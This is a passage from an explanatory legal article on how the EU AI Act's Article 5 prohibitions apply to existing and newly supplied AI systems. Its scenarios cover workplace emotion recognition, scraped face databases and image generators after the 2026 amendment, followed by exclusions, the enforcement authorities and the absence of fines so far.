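The same software is lawful under Article 5 if the call centre uses it on customers, as in the guidelines' example of helping employees cope with angry callers. This use of emotion recognition is high-risk, so the relief in Article 111(2) can apply if the system reached the market before 2 December 2027 and its design stays the same. Switching the software from employees to customers before that date does not affect the relief, because only design changes after it count.

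But a phone call includes the employee's voice as well as the customer's. In a similar example, the Commission accepts cameras that look for suspicious customers in a shop or bank only if the owner makes sure that the system tracks no employees. A call centre would presumably have to analyse only the customer's voice.

According to the guidelines, software that judges mood from written chats is also outside the ban because it does not use biometric data. This reading is a little less secure than it looks, because Article 5(1)(f) refers to systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, for consistency.

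### The vendor of that software

If a vendor sold the software to call centres until the end of 2024, the bans do not apply to those sales. A vendor that delivered a copy in 2023 and has had no contact with the buyer since probably doesn't have to do anything under Article 5, but the buyer must stop using the software on employees.

From 2 February 2025, the vendor may not supply the software to anyone for monitoring employees' emotions. The ban also covers copies that a reseller already had in stock. If a wholesaler bought a copy in 2024 and a call centre buys it in 2026, the second sale is the first supply to a deployer, which the Act calls putting into service.

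The vendor can still sell the software for use on customers. For products with both lawful and unlawful uses, the European Commission expects the provider to exclude the prohibited use in its terms and explain the limits in the instructions. The Commission accepts that a provider often cannot know where a customer will use an emotion recognition feature, but it expects a provider that learns of a particular customer's misuse to act on it.

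An online service is harder to classify. Suppose the vendor runs the software on its own servers and a call centre has subscribed since 2023. Online access counts as supply, so giving access to a customer who signs up in March 2025 is clearly a new supply. The guidelines do not settle whether the vendor places the system on the market again each time an existing customer renews.

The vendor could argue that the ban doesn't cover its supply to this customer, since both of the provider's prohibited acts are first-time events and this customer's first time was in 2023. That argument has some force, but it would be a poor basis for a business because the customer has to stop the monitoring anyway. The vendor also processes the employees' voices itself, so it can hardly claim not to know about the monitoring, and the Commission says a provider may become aware of misuse when the system runs on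 a platform it controls. The safe course is to switch off employee monitoring for every customer in the EU.

### A face database built by scraping

A company spent several years collecting faces from social media and now sells searches of that database. Point (e) bans AI systems that "create or expand" facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping. The AI Act did not forbid the collection before 2 February 2025. Since then, the company has not been allowed to run its scraper, and vendors have had to stop supplying AI tools made for such scraping.

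According to the European Commission, if the owner built a database of faces before the ban applied and no longer expands it by AI-enabled scraping, the database and its use "must comply with the applicable Union data protection rules". The Commission evidently thinks that point (e) does not apply to such a database.

This fits the wording, since a system with its scraper switched off no longer creates or expands a database. The Commission's reading seems better than the opposing view because the ban is about how someone builds a database, and other rules deal with identifying people. The opposing view is that the search engine and the scraper are parts of one AI system, and that selling searches is a use of the system that created the database. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

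It is also unclear when a database has stopped growing. If the company deletes a million old photos and scrapes a million new ones, the total stays the same, but this is very likely an expansion because new faces have entered the database by the prohibited method. The Commission takes a similar view of scraping in stages. A company that scrapes photos of one group of people after another breaches the ban if the end result is the same as untargeted scraping. Adding photos of one named suspect would be different, because the ban does not cover targeted scraping.

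According to the same guidelines, however, untargeted scraping to build a face database has no legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company may therefore have to delete its entire old database even if it avoids a fine under the AI Act.

Point (e) does not cover image collections, old or new, that are used to train or test AI models, if nobody uses them to identify people.

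### An image generator launched before December 2026

In May 2026, a company launched an image generator that can produce realistic pictures of real people. Until 2 December 2026, Article 5 had no specific ban on generating sexual images, though other laws, including criminal law, could already apply. The two new bans have different conditions for providers and deployers.

Under Article 5(1a), added by the European Union in the 2026 amendment, a provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if either of the following is true:

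- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material.
- The prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

A "nudification" app that works on anyone's photo meets the first condition, but a general image generator has to be judged by the second. Recital 12 of the amendment lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art advances, filters that were adequate at the launch in May 2026 may not be in 2028.

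The launch came too early to be a breach. If the company still offers the generator for download, the copies it supplies from 2 December 2026 must meet the new conditions. If it runs the generator as a website with existing users, the same doubt arises as for the vendor's subscription service. But new users keep arriving, and the conditions include correcting misuse that the provider observes or people report, which makes sense only as a continuing task. A provider that left its website unchanged because the launch was lawful would be taking a serious risk. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, so its final position is not yet known.

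Whether a deployer breaches the bans depends on its purpose in using the system. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards to make pictures of furniture does not breach them, even if an indecent image appears by accident. An agency breaches them if it uses the same generator to undress a celebrity, or gets around another generator's good safeguards to do so. This applies from 2 December 2026, however long the agency has had the software.

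The ban on intimate images of identifiable people, point (ba), has several limits:

- The depiction must be realistic. A cartoonish or physically impossible body is outside the ban, but a credible face or voice in an absurd setting is not.
- The person must not have given explicit consent to that particular generation or manipulation. A provider whose system is meant for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.
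- Editing an existing intimate image is allowed if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening the picture or replacing the background is an example.

The ban on child sexual abuse material, point (bb), applies regardless of consent. The only exception is for cases where national law recognises a defence, such as a police investigation. Recital 13 also mentions legitimate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce the material to check its safeguards.

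### Exclusions that do not depend on age

Some systems are outside the bans, but for reasons that apply equally to old and new ones. The exclusion for military, defence and national security covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for those purposes, whoever owns them. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use, according to the European Commission. Police work does not count as national security merely because it concerns public safety.

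The Act excludes systems made solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development until someone places the system on the market or puts it into service, but it does not generally exclude testing in real-world conditions. The Commission says, for example, that a town trying out facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to follow the Act's rules.

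People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, such as facial recognition at their own front door, have no duties as deployers. The Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal, so someone who generates child sexual abuse material at home cannot rely on this exclusion. The exclusion covers only the user, so the provider of a nudification app must obey the new bans even if all its customers are private individuals.

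Besides its exceptions for medical and safety reasons and for live facial recognition, Article 5 allows police to use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban on biometric categorisation also doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU justice policy and may decide not to apply some of the bans on police use.

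### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that supervise product rules, enforce the bans in most cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for the EU's own institutions. A country can divide the work among several authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a draft law that Ireland published in February 2026 would have the Workplace Relations Commission deal with emotion recognition at work, the central bank with financial services, and the media and data protection regulators with parts of the rest.

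With some exceptions, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group that provides the system, as many chatbots and image generators are. It also has exclusive responsibility for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the examples above, national authorities would deal with the call centre and the advertising agency, while the AI Office would deal with the image generator's provider if it had developed the underlying model itself.

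Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the competent authority. The European Commission has an online tool for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission also says that individuals and organisations can enforce the new bans directly in court. They could already do this with the original bans before any fines were available, so an employee of the call centre could have gone to court in March 2025.

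Besides fining a company, the AI Office can order it to comply by a set date, make the company's own promises binding, and impose a further penalty for each day of delay. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. National penalties may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

The AI Office's five-year time limit runs from the day of a single infringement, or from the end of a continuing or repeated one. If a company used its own image generator to produce prohibited images from December 2026 until 1 March 2028, the AI Office could act until about 1 March 2033, or later if something interrupts the period. This limit applies only to the AI Office. Time limits in cases before national authorities generally depend on national law.

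### The lack of fines so far

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans. As of early December 2026, no fine or formal decision under Article 5 has been widely reported, although a minor national case could have gone unnoticed.

Recent news about enforcement mostly concerns other rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained powers over AI models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros. These fines are separate from those for prohibited practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the AI Office had briefed an advisory body on its enforcement work and that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questioning falls far short of a finding that someone breached Article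 5.

On 2 December 2026, the day the new bans took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act.

Enforcement may have started quietly because many countries were late in setting up their authorities and responsibility is scattered. Some owners have presumably just stopped using the banned systems. Data protection authorities had also already acted against some of the same practices under the GDPR, which may have made a new case under the AI Act less urgent.

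A practice that Article 5 prohibits remains unlawful even if no authority has acted against it. If the call centre has kept its software running on employees since 2023, an authority probably cannot fine it for the period before 2 August 2025, when the rules on fines began to apply. But the authority can fine the call centre for continuing after that date, and a court can order it to stop.
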